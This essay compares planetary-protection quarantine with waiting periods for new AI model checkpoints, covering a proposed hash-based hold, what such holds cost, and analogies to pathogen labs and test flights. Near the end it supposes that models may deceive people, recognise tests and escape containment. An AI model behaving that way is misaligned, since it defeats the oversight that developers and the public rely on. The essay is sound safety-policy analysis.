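NASA quarantined three crews between 1969 and 1971, and the next samples to need containment may not arrive until 2031. With so few missions, an agency can build a special laboratory and prepare for years. A developer may save hundreds of checkpoints in that time, so it needs a procedure that staff can repeat cheaply.

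annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes one. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies an exact set of weights, for each checkpoint it might want to use. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply once a model family became substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and small, harmless models would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could allow the early use of one named checkpoint against a specific incident.

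Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking it but decided that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Continued training also makes the delay easier to bear, because the waits overlap. If a developer files one checkpoint a day and each wait is 10 days, staff can start using a new checkpoint every day after the first 10 days, always 10 days behind the latest version. Overlapping the waits does not reduce the amount of testing, since 10 checkpoints are under test at any time, so a developer would probably file only those it seriously meant to use.

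Developers handle new checkpoints far more often than space agencies quarantine returned samples, so they get more practice and can correct faults in their procedures within weeks. By the time Tianwen-3 returns, about 60 years will have passed since the last Apollo quarantine, and hardly anyone who ran it will be available to help.

### What waiting costs

Space agencies also compete, as they did during Apollo, but an agency has its own reason to seal a sample, because dirt from Earth would ruin it for science. Even Zubrin writes that everyone agrees on this. An AI company likewise wants to protect its weights from thieves, but it gains much less from leaving a finished model unused while competitors sell theirs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief Amodei warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He concludes that spending more on safety is not enough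 unless companies also slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

StanislavKrym's post also quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the delay, and its median, which Lifland reported on 1 December 2026, was two to three days. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues during the six weeks, so researchers can keep improving their methods and the postponed run starts with better ones.

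If the estimate is roughly right, a 42-day hold sets progress back by only about 5 to 7 percent of that time, or two to three days. Competition would then be a weaker excuse for skipping a hold than it first appears, though a company may still lose customers to a rival that launches earlier. The hold would also give everyone else very little extra time to prepare, so its value would depend mostly on what Anthropic's staff do to improve security and alignment during those weeks.

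Waiting before using a finished model for research has a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate when AI would reach superintelligence, an ability far beyond that of any human. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because each new generation of models has to wait. They are still short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

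A rule that made all developers wait equally long would largely remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting. Amodei thinks one company can also influence others by example. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is modest evidence, since it is his account of his own company. Lifland doubts that action within the United States would be enough. His group thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

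Because developers produce checkpoints often and compete with each other, quarantine is a greater burden for checkpoints than for returned samples, but no less necessary. Short, standard holds that apply to every developer therefore suit checkpoints better than elaborate holds that a single company designs for itself.

### Ritual against a hazard that is not there

Critics can argue that the comparison encourages AI developers to copy expensive precautions that serve little purpose. Apollo's crews spent weeks in isolation to guard against lunar germs, which turned out not to exist. Zubrin blames planetary protection for a Mars sample-return plan that needed several spacecraft and a meeting in orbit. He thinks a single rocket could have launched a mission that sent the sample straight home. He also objects to a 1998 plan to steer the sample past Earth if the signal confirming its containment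 failed. If precautions make a mission so expensive that it never flies, scientists lose what they would have learned from it.

The standard for ending the precautions can also be impossible to meet. The National Research Council advised care with Martian material until knowledge of Mars had effectively reduced the risk to zero. No test could show that a capable AI model poses effectively no risk, so a developer that adopted this standard would never release one.

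Ritual also takes attention away from more ordinary dangers. Casagrande told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that escapes from laboratories studying Earth germs are a "way, way more serious" risk than space microbes. A developer could make the same mistake by assigning its best engineers to guard an unused checkpoint while criminals misuse the model it already sells.

This is a strong case against long holds for small models and minor updates, but a much weaker one against long holds for the largest training runs, because tests of earlier models have already found the abilities that holds guard against.

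### Trusting the walls too much

The opposite danger is that a developer builds a good containment system and believes that containment has made the model safe. A Mars rock can stay in its laboratory forever and still be useful, because scientists can study it there. A company trains a model to use it, so every successful model eventually leaves quarantine. From then on, safety depends on how the model behaves, on filters and monitoring, and on the people who use it.

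Containment also does not improve the model being contained. A checkpoint that tends to deceive people when it enters quarantine will still do so when it leaves, unless someone retrains it. Lifland and his colleagues do not think developers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. If they are right, a developer could complete every hold on schedule and still not know how to make its most powerful model safe.

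Containment may also become less reliable as models improve, because a model, unlike a rock, may get better at escaping and may recognise a test. With the strongest models, trusting containment too much is more dangerous than holding a harmless checkpoint for too long, because the harm from an unnecessary hold is limited and the harm from an escape may not be.

### Pathogen laboratories and test flights

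In some respects, handling untested checkpoints is less like handling returned samples than like testing new aircraft or doing research in which scientists deliberately alter germs, for example to learn whether a flu virus could spread more easily.

| | Mars sample | Altered germ | New aircraft | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did people make it?** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Is there evidence of danger beforehand?** | Very little | Yes, from the original germ | Yes, from earlier crashes | Yes, from earlier models |
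| **Can people undo an escape or a faulty release?** | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Usually, by grounding it | Only if nobody else has the weights |
| **Is the aim to put it into general use?** | No | No | Yes | Usually |

Pathogen research is a better guide than planetary protection to deciding whether to create a hazard at all. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a review before funding. An AI regulator could likewise review a large training run before it starts. Planetary protection offers no model for this, because any life on Mars would already exist.

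Laboratories also have a record of real accidents. A King's College London study, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted 71 accidental or deliberate releases of infectious germs between 1975 and 2016, almost two a year. The count isn't limited to altered germs, and some releases probably went unreported. Even so, safety planners can check their calculations against it, while Mars missions have no such record. AI developers could build a similar one if they reported their containment failures to a common body.

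Test flights are a better guide once a checkpoint has passed its first tests and staff begin to use it. A test pilot starts with gentle manoeuvres and goes faster and higher only after engineers have studied the earlier flights. A developer could extend a model's permissions in the same way, from reading files to changing them, and then from test systems to real ones. If something went wrong, the developer could withdraw those permissions, much as an airline grounds a faulty aircraft. But a developer can withdraw permissions only from copies it controls, so it would still need to guard the checkpoint against theft as strictly as a laboratory guards its pathogens.
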